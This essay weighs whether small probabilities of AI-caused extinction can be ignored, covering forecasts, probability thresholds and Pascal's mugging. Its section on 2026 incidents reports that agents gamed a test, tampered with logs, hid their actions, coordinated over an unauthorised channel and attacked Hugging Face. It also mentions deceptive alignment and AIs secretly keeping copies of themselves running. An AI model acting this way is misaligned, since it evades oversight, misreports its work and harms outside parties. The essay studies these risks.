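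Nearly all of these figures are only rough baseline probabilities, because a forecaster who estimates the chance of extinction will usually allow for how governments and companies will respond. A reader of Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasts assume governments will ban the technology or seriously curb it. In the Delphi study, safeguards cut the number of risks above 10% from 18 to five. A low forecast may therefore partly reflect confidence that people will take the danger seriously, and that confidence would be a poor reason for them not to.

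### The lowest estimates

A median of 0.38% is not enough to support the claim that the probability is tiny. The estimates from the lowest quarter of superforecasters offer stronger support. Their exact figures are hard to recover, but AI as Normal Technology puts the upper end of that quarter at least 100 times below the AI experts' upper quartile of 12%, or at most 0.12%. Some individual answers may have been far lower.

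Those answers don't rest on a calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed the forecasters' reasons and found speculation on both sides. Optimists, for instance, suggested that an AI seeking resources might look for them in space instead of on Earth. This may be sensible, but it is hard to see how it could justify a figure of one in a trillion rather than one in a thousand.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is probably the best-known expert with a low estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites him as believing that the probability is effectively zero, and cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% at the other extreme. Field emailed 1,090 people to find out what drives such disagreements, and 111 of them (about 10%), mostly academic AI researchers, responded to the survey.

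Field asked survey respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent, and expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The people who worried least were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Field takes this as a sign that safety researchers need to explain their concepts better, but it could also mean that people who find the worry implausible don't read about it.

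Overall, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks. If the same people responded to both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. People can therefore think a risk is overstated without thinking it is negligible. For example, someone who believes the risk is 1% but keeps hearing estimates of 50% could reasonably agree with both statements.

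A sceptic can get a very small probability of catastrophe by breaking it into steps and assuming that the steps are independent. If extinction requires three things to go wrong, each with a 1% chance, the combined probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. Eight such steps give one in 10 quadrillion, the chance that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger. But the steps are unlikely to be independent. A world in which companies deploy AIs with dangerous goals is probably also one in which they are bad at noticing this and slow to turn the AIs off.

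### Thresholds from Buffon to Monton

The idea of ignoring small probabilities altogether grew out of a gambling puzzle, now called the St. Petersburg paradox, that Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713. In a common version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The probability halves whenever the prize doubles, so every possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected value:

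1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/8 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

The expected payoff of the St. Petersburg game is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few ducats to play. In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people should treat very improbable cases as impossible. He did not specify a probability threshold, so later writers had to find one.

Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000. According to the mortality tables of his day, a healthy man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within the next 24 hours. Such a man does not fear dying that day, so Buffon concluded that anybody can treat a probability this small as zero. In the coin game, this rules out every prize after the thirteenth toss and lowers the expected value to 6.5 ducats.

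The mathematician Condorcet thought this threshold was too high and looked for a difference in risk that people do not notice. He put the chance of dying suddenly within a given week at one in 30,160 for a man of 37 and one in 24,960 for a man of 47. Because men of 47 do not feel noticeably less safe than men of 37, he took the difference as his threshold, which is one in 144,768, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

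Borel, a French mathematician writing in the 1940s, set the threshold for ignoring a probability in ordinary life at one in a million. This was about a Parisian's daily chance of dying in a traffic accident, and he thought that anyone who stayed indoors to avoid it would seem mad. For events that might happen to anyone on Earth, he divided this threshold by roughly a billion, the order of magnitude of the world's population, and got 10⁻¹⁵. For events on the scale of the universe, he used 10⁻⁵⁰.

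Monton revived Bernoulli's proposal in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. He puts his own threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and thinks that reasonable people can choose different ones. His threshold is high enough to exclude the promise made by Bostrom's mugger, which had a probability of 10⁻¹⁶.

Buffon, Condorcet and Borel, in his example of the Parisian, all justify their thresholds by noting that people already ignore risks of that size in their own lives. But ignoring a risk to oneself over a day, or a week in Condorcet's case, doesn't show that people would ignore the same probability if everyone they knew would die too. Borel's much lower threshold for the whole Earth suggests that he thought the number of people involved should matter, although he was trying to identify events that nobody will ever observe, not to judge how bad disasters are.

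### One in a million in safety regulation

Regulators also use one in a million as a threshold. In 1973 the US Food and Drug Administration, deciding how much residue from cancer-causing animal drugs to allow in meat, proposed to treat a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100 million as negligible. In 1977 it settled on one in a million. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally aims for an extra lifetime cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million when it cleans up contaminated land. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as broadly acceptable. Lawyers call a risk too small to be worth regulating *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

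These figures all describe the risk to each exposed person. Suppose a pollutant gives each of the world's 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying from it. About 8,000 people will die. Now suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before, but almost certainly nobody will die. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would treat the two cases alike. Anyone who cares about future generations would not, because only the second could end humanity.

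Safety regulators apply stricter standards to accidents that kill many people at once. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers a single accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 per year. Dutch guidelines for hazardous installations have gone further, setting a limit of one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills at least 10 people and one in 10 million for one that kills at least 100. Under the Dutch limits, each tenfold rise in deaths lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold, whereas a constant limit on expected deaths would lower it only tenfold.

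Extending the Dutch line to 8 billion deaths would give a limit of about 10⁻²³ per year. The line was designed for chemical plants, so it is a poor guide to extinction risk. But the extrapolation does undermine the idea that regulators have already agreed to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Their one-in-a-million figure applies to an individual's risk of death, and their limits for accidents that kill many people fall as the number of deaths rises.

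### Acting on one-in-a-million risks

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues that people routinely and sensibly act on risks of about one in a million. He suggests this as a very cautious threshold, at or above which no risk should prompt worries about Pascal's mugging. He considers a probability of 10⁻² definitely not Pascalian, and 10⁻¹⁰ a reasonable example of one that is.

One of his examples is engine failure on airliners. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and airliners can fly on the other engine, so engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still practise for it in simulators and plan for it before every take-off, though each precaution alone prevents, on average, only a tiny fraction of a crash. Most people consider this diligence and would be alarmed by a pilot who considered it falling for a Pascal's mugging.

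Lewis also uses voting as an example. The chance that one vote decides an election is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the race is. With more than 10 million voters, it is below one in a million. Someone who votes because the better party would benefit millions of people is therefore acting on a very small probability of a large benefit, and few would call this irrational.

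These examples are weak because the events are common in total. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per flight will happen sooner or later. An airline that ignored probabilities below one in a million would still have reason to train its pilots if it considered its whole schedule rather than one flight at a time. The same is true of building inspectors and most of the other safety professionals Lewis mentions. Human extinction can happen only once, so there is no larger set of cases to average over.

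His asteroid example avoids this problem. He puts the chance of a planet-killing impact between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and most people are still glad that astronomers look for such asteroids. But asteroid defence is cheap, so the example shows that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth spending some money to reduce, but not how much.

Lewis allows that we may be overcautious in some of these cases, and that laxer aviation rules might be worth an extra crash or two a year. But he argues that showing this would require an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, and that it isn't enough to say one in a million is too small to count. He limits his claim to probabilities of about 10⁻⁶ and above, and accepts that something different may be right at 10⁻⁶⁰.

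### How far apart the numbers are

The table shows how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) separate four of the published estimates from the thresholds. A value of 3.0 means the estimate is 1,000 times the threshold.

| Threshold | AI researchers' median, 2024 (10%) | AI experts' median, 2022 (3%) | Superforecasters' median, 2022 (0.38%) | AI experts' lower quartile, 2022 (0.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
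| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Borel (ordinary life) and regulators, 1 in a million | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Borel (whole Earth), 10⁻¹⁵ | 14.0 | 13.5 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| Monton, 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 14.3 | 13.8 | 12.9 | 12.7 |

None of these estimates is below any of the thresholds. Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious guess of 0.1% over the coming century isn't either, and it is 10 times Buffon's threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark implies a limit of about 0.015% for a techno-optimist, and even that is slightly above Buffon's threshold.

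Only estimates near the bottom of the range could fall below any of the thresholds. A superforecaster's estimate of 0.005% would be below Buffon's threshold but above the others. If LeCun's "effectively zero" means less than one in a million, his estimate is below the thresholds of Buffon, Condorcet and Borel's Parisian, and he could ignore the risk of extinction from AI under any of the three. For his estimate to fall below Monton's threshold, he would have to think that extinction from AI was at least 200 million times less likely than a planet-killing asteroid in the next century, using the lower of Lewis's two figures. It is hard to imagine evidence about a new technology that could support that much confidence.

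A critic might object that the table compares risks over different periods. Buffon's threshold is a risk per day, while the tournament's question covered the 78 years to 2100. Spread evenly over those years, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 7.5 million per day, which is below the thresholds of both Buffon and Borel's Parisian. The AI experts' 3% is about one in a million per day, close to Borel's figure. But dividing a risk into days can make nearly any danger look negligible. Buffon's 56-year-old will certainly die eventually, even though the chance of dying on any given day is negligible.

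A fairer comparison uses the period that the decision covers. Governments that regulate AI or fund safety research are making decisions for years or decades, so the longer-term estimates are the relevant ones. The lifetime limits that US agencies use for cancer risk cover about the same length of time as the tournament's question, so the two can be compared directly. The superforecasters' median is 3,800 times the strictest of those limits, which is one in a million.

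The British limits are annual, so the estimates need converting to annual risks. The superforecasters' median is equivalent to about one in 20,000 per year, roughly 50 times what the Health and Safety Executive considers broadly acceptable. It is below one in 10,000 per year, the most that the agency will normally tolerate for members of the public. Industries whose risks fall between those two levels must keep reducing them until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The AI experts' median is about one in 2,600 per year, which is above the upper limit. These standards concern risk to individuals, so they don't account for whatever is especially bad about everyone dying together.

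These comparisons all use the baseline probability. In the invented example, Option C would reduce the probability by one in 100,000, which is a tenth of Buffon's threshold, slightly above Condorcet's, and 20 billion times Monton's.

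## When an estimate is ungrounded rather than small

A critic can accept the arithmetic about thresholds and still object that the estimates are guesses. If AI experts have no basis for saying 3%, it doesn't matter that 3% is 300 times Buffon's threshold. This is the main argument of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, and it is harder to answer than the claim that the probability is tiny. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or personal judgement, but that none of these works for extinction from AI.

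### Frequencies, theories and guesses

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. In 2015 a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, thinks such comparisons are still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is much less like anything in the past. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these comparisons helps estimate how likely companies are to build a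 superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of observed frequencies. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a physical model of this kind for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Even if they are right, their estimates wouldn't help anyone work out whether people could control such an AI.

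That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in 10.

The wording of the question can also change the estimate greatly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. As titotal points out, at least one of these answers must be wrong by orders of magnitude. Experts might be more consistent than these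 members of the public, but it would be worth asking them in the second format.

### Whether a track record would help

Forecasters who can't explain an estimate might ask people to trust their record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting something as different as extinction from AI. They add that even a long record would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small probabilities.

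Their example has two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a different set of events. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. F is the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

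The number of forecasts needed to tell F from G depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. G goes wrong on only a fraction ε of events. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so across all events it is roughly ε² and ε³ respectively. Each forecaster's score also varies by chance, with a variance of about 0.1 per forecast, so an average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). The difference between F and G shows only if this standard deviation is well below F's advantage.

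| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per forecast | about ε², or 10⁻⁴ | about ε³, or 10⁻⁶ |
| Forecasts needed | about 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸ | about 1/ε⁶, or 10¹² |

Nobody will ever make a hundred million forecasts, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

That is too strong. The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, so the luck in one set doesn't cancel the luck in the other. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Looking only at rare events would take even fewer. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. But nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction from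 AI, so the conclusion still holds in this case.

Forecasters may also have reasons to guess high. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while someone who gives 1% to an event that never happens loses almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will therefore report something near the top of it. titotal describes a similar habit, humility bias, using an imaginary friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes. When asked how likely Yellowstone is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, Ed says 5%, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

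Guesses can also be far too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, which comes to 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Silver later accepted that this was much too low, and titotal's explanation is that a candidate who survived one stage was more likely to survive the next. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate AI risk too. They set this possibility aside because people use high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restricting AI.

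### Risks that research could settle

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between uncertainty that comes from not having found something out and uncertainty about how the future will unfold. Only the first kind makes a risk speculative in their sense. The 2% estimate for the asteroid YR4 was of this kind, because the asteroid was already either on course to hit Earth or not, and the 2% only reflected imprecise measurements. A 10% estimate of nuclear war in the next decade is of the second kind, because more research probably won't reveal whether the war will happen.

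Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, like an impact from the asteroid YR4, because it depends on assumptions about AI that research can show to be true or false. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give such a system that much power. If a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A more sophisticated worry is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect an AI's internals and use other AIs to help detect it.

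The comparison with YR4 is limited because astronomers were measuring one asteroid, while companies keep building new AIs. Evidence that this year's systems are safe would not show that next year's are. Whether a dangerous AI caused a catastrophe would also depend on how companies and governments behaved, which is as hard to predict as a nuclear war. Some uncertainty would probably remain however much research people did.

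### Giving reasons to people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned about governments' use of extinction forecasts. They accept that these forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, and they don't think anyone has to justify odds on the Kentucky Derby, since people are free to ignore them. But a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's hunch is enough. This matters most when a policy is expensive and its costs fall unevenly. For example, a government that banned the open release of AI models would be asking the people who benefit from them to make a sacrifice because of a danger that may not exist.

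Narayanan and Kapoor think the 2024 dispute over California's AI safety bill supports their argument. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests. Others were scholars and advocates of technological progress, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of these objected because they thought the government was overstepping its legitimate authority by acting on premises they didn't share.

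This argument is much stronger against restrictions than against spending. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast licences for AI developers with funding for defences, and they want governments to fund more research on AI risks. Their demand for justification would be only a minor obstacle to Option C in the invented example if it paid for research and defences, but the government would need better evidence than a survey if it required a licensing system.

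People who fear a catastrophe can also use the same argument to support restrictions, because allowing companies to build a technology that might kill everyone imposes a risk on people who have reasonable objections to it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That makes sense if doing nothing leaves everyone alone, but less sense if it exposes some people to a danger that others create.

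### Whether to treat an ungrounded risk as zero

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the probability of extinction, though they do not say that this probability is zero. A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be helpful if it is high.

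Someone who doesn't know which forecasters to believe can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely it seems to be right. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI experts' median of 3% is correct and a 90% chance that the true risk is one in a million. The overall probability is

0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

The result is 30 times Buffon's threshold and close to the superforecasters' median, and nearly all of it comes from the estimate that the minister thinks is probably wrong. The total would still be 0.3% if the sceptics said zero, so only more confidence in the sceptics would lower it. To get below one in 10,000, the minister would have to give the experts less than a one in 300 chance of being right, and to get below one in a million, less than one in 30,000.

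The estimate for YR4 had the same form, with a 2% chance of a certain impact and a 98% chance of a certain miss. Astronomers did not round the 2% down to zero.

This averaging is only as good as its weights. If an 80% forecast of an alien landing has a 10% chance of being right, the overall probability is at least 8%, which would be high enough to make us prepare for aliens. But nobody should give that forecast a 10% chance of being right when the forecaster has offered no evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the minister's 10% is another guess. They discuss Bostrom's advice to allow for errors in one's own risk assessment, and point out that a model can't be used to estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong.

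Critics are right that averaging doesn't ground the number. But it shows how confident someone has to be to ignore the risk altogether, and the unreliability of the forecasts is a poor reason to be 99.997% sure that one of them is wrong. A critic can refuse to name a probability, but the government still has to choose between S and C. If it counts only present lives and picks S to save as many as it can, it is assuming that C would reduce the risk by less than one in 800,000.

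### Shrinking the estimate

A sceptic can instead use Bayesian adjustment, which shrinks an estimate towards what one would have expected without it. Less reliable estimates shrink more.

Suppose a government believes that a billion-dollar programme typically saves about 10,000 lives, and that about two-thirds of programmes fall within a factor of 10 of that. It then sees the estimate that Option C would save 10¹¹ lives, counting future people, and thinks that estimates of this kind are right to within a factor of 1,000 about two-thirds of the time. In powers of ten, the expectation is 4, give or take 1, and the estimate is 11, give or take 3. If both follow bell curves, each gets a weight of one over the square of its margin, so the adjusted figure is

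(4 × 1 + 11 × 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 4.7,

or about 50,000 lives. C's lead over S falls from ten million times to five times. If the government trusted the estimate to within a factor of 10, the adjusted figure would be 7.5, or about 30 million lives.

Bayesian adjustment explains why a speculative calculation can deserve little weight even when nobody has found a mistake in it. It isn't a reason to dismiss work on extinction, because the estimate for a programme with good evidence of its effects would shrink much less. It also gives no direct information about the baseline probability.

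The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. A government with these initial beliefs gives a programme only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being as good as C's estimate implies, which is a very strong claim to make before looking at any evidence. The 50,000 is also a median. Expected value uses the average, which is more than 500,000 lives because the range of possibilities has a long upper tail.

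*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, examines the gap between medians and averages. It uses a survey of 42 people, mostly from communities interested in AI risk, about six steps that could lead to an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. After allowing for the wide spread in people's answers, the essay gives a best estimate of 1.6% and finds that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

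This happens because one unlikely step is enough to make the whole chain unlikely. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 99%, independently of the others. Of the eight equally likely combinations, one has every step at 99%, which makes the risk 97%. In the other seven, the risk is below 1%. The risk is therefore probably below 1%, but the average across all eight is 12.5%.

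For a decision that can't wait, 12.5% is the right figure to use in an expected-value calculation, because it is the chance of catastrophe given what we know. The low median matters when there is time to learn more. A government that found out which of the eight cases was real might save a great deal of money, or discover that the danger was extreme. The essay therefore recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. Its author does not regard 1.6% as negligible, and would think very hard before donating bone marrow if the operation carried that chance of death.

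Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. Their suggestions to the Knight First Amendment Institute include funding research, monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, and protecting whistleblowers.

### The incidents of 2026

If loss of control is a speculative risk, evidence should be able to change estimates of it. In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents (AIs that carry out a series of actions with little human help) did things their developers had not authorised.

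The most serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, from the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The attack caused no major damage.

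Other developers reported smaller incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. In one UK AI Security Institute test, agents took unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. These figures offer a rough reference class for one step towards a catastrophe, though the rates differ so much that they probably reflect the tests as much as the AIs. They don't help estimate how often such an incident would lead to anything worse.

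The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that ordinary testing will catch badly behaved systems. The agents misbehaved during a test, where one would hope to find a problem, and OpenAI afterwards delayed its largest planned training run. But OpenAI didn't notice until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Some agents also tried to hide what they were doing. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, a few briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

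The attack is much weaker evidence that AIs will try to take over. The agents were trying to pass a test, and about a third of the tasks were impossible by accident. In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff notes that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. He still considers the episode a warning that AI can amplify small human errors.

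Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), she calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Platformer quotes her as saying that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is her judgement of how much worse the agents' behaviour would have to get, not the probability of a takeover. She expects that within about six months AIs will be able to secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company, and thinks that another jump in cooperation and deceptiveness could motivate them to try. That forecast is as subjective as the others, but people can check it much sooner than a forecast about 2100.

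The investigators used an OpenAI model to analyse thousands of pages of records. They did not notice it misleading them, but they say they cannot rule it out. They did not examine a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems.

Many security specialists blame the companies for neglecting basic precautions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that words like "rogue" draw attention away from managers' decisions and could give OpenAI a defence in the official inquiries. On this view, the attack is evidence about how companies behave. It is still relevant to catastrophe, since a careless company with a more capable AI could do more harm.

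In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two camps. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also say that keeping control of more capable agents will take substantial investment, though they are cautiously optimistic that it can be done. They describe how new evidence has changed their views on AI safety, as one would hope if the risk is speculative in their sense.

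How far the incidents should move the minister's 0.3% depends on how surprising they would be on each view. Suppose the minister thinks that incidents like these had an 80% chance of happening if the experts are right about the risk, and a 20% chance if the sceptics are. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the experts are right rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%,

and the overall risk rises from 0.3% to about 0.9%. But if careless security made the incidents 80% likely on either view, the minister should stay at 0.3%. There is some support for this, because exercises that simulated a loss of control at an AI company in 2025 had already found monitoring and response lagging well behind what AIs could do, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The two explanations would come apart if companies adopted the known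 methods of control and agents still got out.

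## The difference one actor can make to the probability

A minister convinced that the risk was 50% would still not have an answer for everyone who compares AI risk work to Pascal's wager. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley 2026) explains why with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he is telling the truth, but he points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

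The stranger is right about the 50%, but it gives you no reason to pay. The offer is a mugging because paying has only a tiny chance of changing the result. That chance is one in two bajillion, since half the time the coin would have landed heads anyway. Even if hell were certain without his help, the chance would only double. The offer would be just as bad without the religious setting, for example if the stranger promised to deflect an asteroid that had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

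The difference an action makes to the probability of catastrophe is the baseline probability multiplied by the share of it that the action removes. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for a billion dollars of spending comes from a baseline of 0.1% and a share of 1%. A higher baseline makes the difference larger unless the share falls at least in proportion.

A commenter on Thornley's post defended people who answer the Pascal comparison by saying that the risk is high. The commenter said these people are usually arguing about what society should do, with critics who already accept that society could do a lot about a large risk. Thornley agreed that this is a safe assumption about the US government. But he had mostly heard the reply given to individuals worried about their own careers, and it is far from obvious that a particular person can reduce a large risk.

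Thornley doesn't think AI safety work is a mugging. He argues that the situation is still unsettled, and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This shows that they could have some influence, but not how much. Many people are that close to a president, and most have no noticeable effect on policy. His only estimate of his readers' chance of making a difference is that it is far higher than one in a bajillion.

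### Small probabilities and small differences

Thornley's coin illustrates Tarsney's distinction between a small probability and a small difference between two middling probabilities. Tarsney explains the distinction with a pair of choices. In his tables, ε is a small number, here one in a million, and each cell gives an amount of value, such as lives saved.

In the simpler choice, the large gain is very unlikely whatever happens.

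| | State 1 (99.9998%) | State 2 (0.0002%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The sure gain has an expected value of 1 and the long shot has 2, but many people would still take the sure gain.

In the more complicated choice, the large gain has roughly an even chance of happening whichever option you pick.

| | State 1 (49.9999%) | State 2 (50.0001%) |
|---|---|---|
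| Sure gain | 1,000,001 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Here the sure gain adds 1 to whatever would have happened otherwise, and the long shot moves the million from the slightly less likely state to the slightly more likely one. The expected values are 500,000 and 500,001, so the long shot is ahead by 1, as before. No state is improbable, and the only tiny quantity is the difference between the two options' chances of getting the million, which is two in a million. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds taking the long shot fanatical in the simpler choice will find it fanatical here too.

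He also thinks real decisions are nearly always of the more complicated kind, and his examples are voting and existential risk. Your candidate already has some middling chance of winning if you stay at home, and your vote raises it very slightly. If you watch television for an hour instead, you will be a little better off whoever wins. Similarly, there is already a substantial probability of catastrophe, and a well-chosen donation slightly lowers it. If you give the money to very poor people instead, they will be less poor whether or not the catastrophe happens.

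A voter will almost certainly have no effect on the result, so voting doesn't look much like Tarsney's table at first. If a win for your candidate is worth a million hours of television, the table for voting looks more like this.

| | Loses either way (49.9999%) | Your vote decides (0.0002%) | Wins either way (49.9999%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch television | 1 | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| Vote | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

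Voting gives a 50.0001% chance of 1,000,000 and otherwise nothing, the same as the long shot when the million is about as likely as not. Watching television likewise matches the sure gain. The two tables therefore describe the same chances of the same outcomes and differ only in what your choice changes. The voter probably changes nothing, whereas someone who takes the long shot in Tarsney's table is certain to gain or lose about a million compared with the sure gain.

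Whether it matters that one actor can make only a tiny difference to the probability depends on what people should care about. Tarsney thinks we should care about how well things turn out, and that we see tiny probabilities in these cases only because we tend to think about the difference we make ourselves. Others think donors should look at their chance of making a difference. On that view, someone who ignores tiny probabilities could ignore the one state of the world in which her vote decides the election or her donation prevents extinction.

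Tarsney's view seems better for someone trying to help other people. The people who would benefit from the better outcome have the same chance of getting it in both tables, and no reason to care whether it would have happened anyway. But his view doesn't make existential risk work any less Pascalian. He expects the long shot to seem just as fanatical when every probability is middling, so he concludes that an anti-fanatic principle has to cover small differences as well as small probabilities. He then argues that any principle this broad conflicts with some very weak assumptions about rational choice.

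### Estimates for actors of different sizes

The table gives rough figures for how much different actors could lower the probability of extinction or a comparably bad catastrophe. The last row is an invented example.

| Actor | Reduction | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Donor giving $4,000 to pandemic prevention | 1 in 125 trillion | The risk is 1 in 22,000 over the next century, $250 billion would remove 1% of it, and the donor gets a proportional share |
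| Donor giving $4,000 to AI safety | 1 in 25 billion | The risk is 0.1% over the next century, $1 billion would remove 1% of it, and the donor gets a proportional share |
| One person's career in AI safety | 1 in 20,000 or less | A forum commenter's rough estimate |
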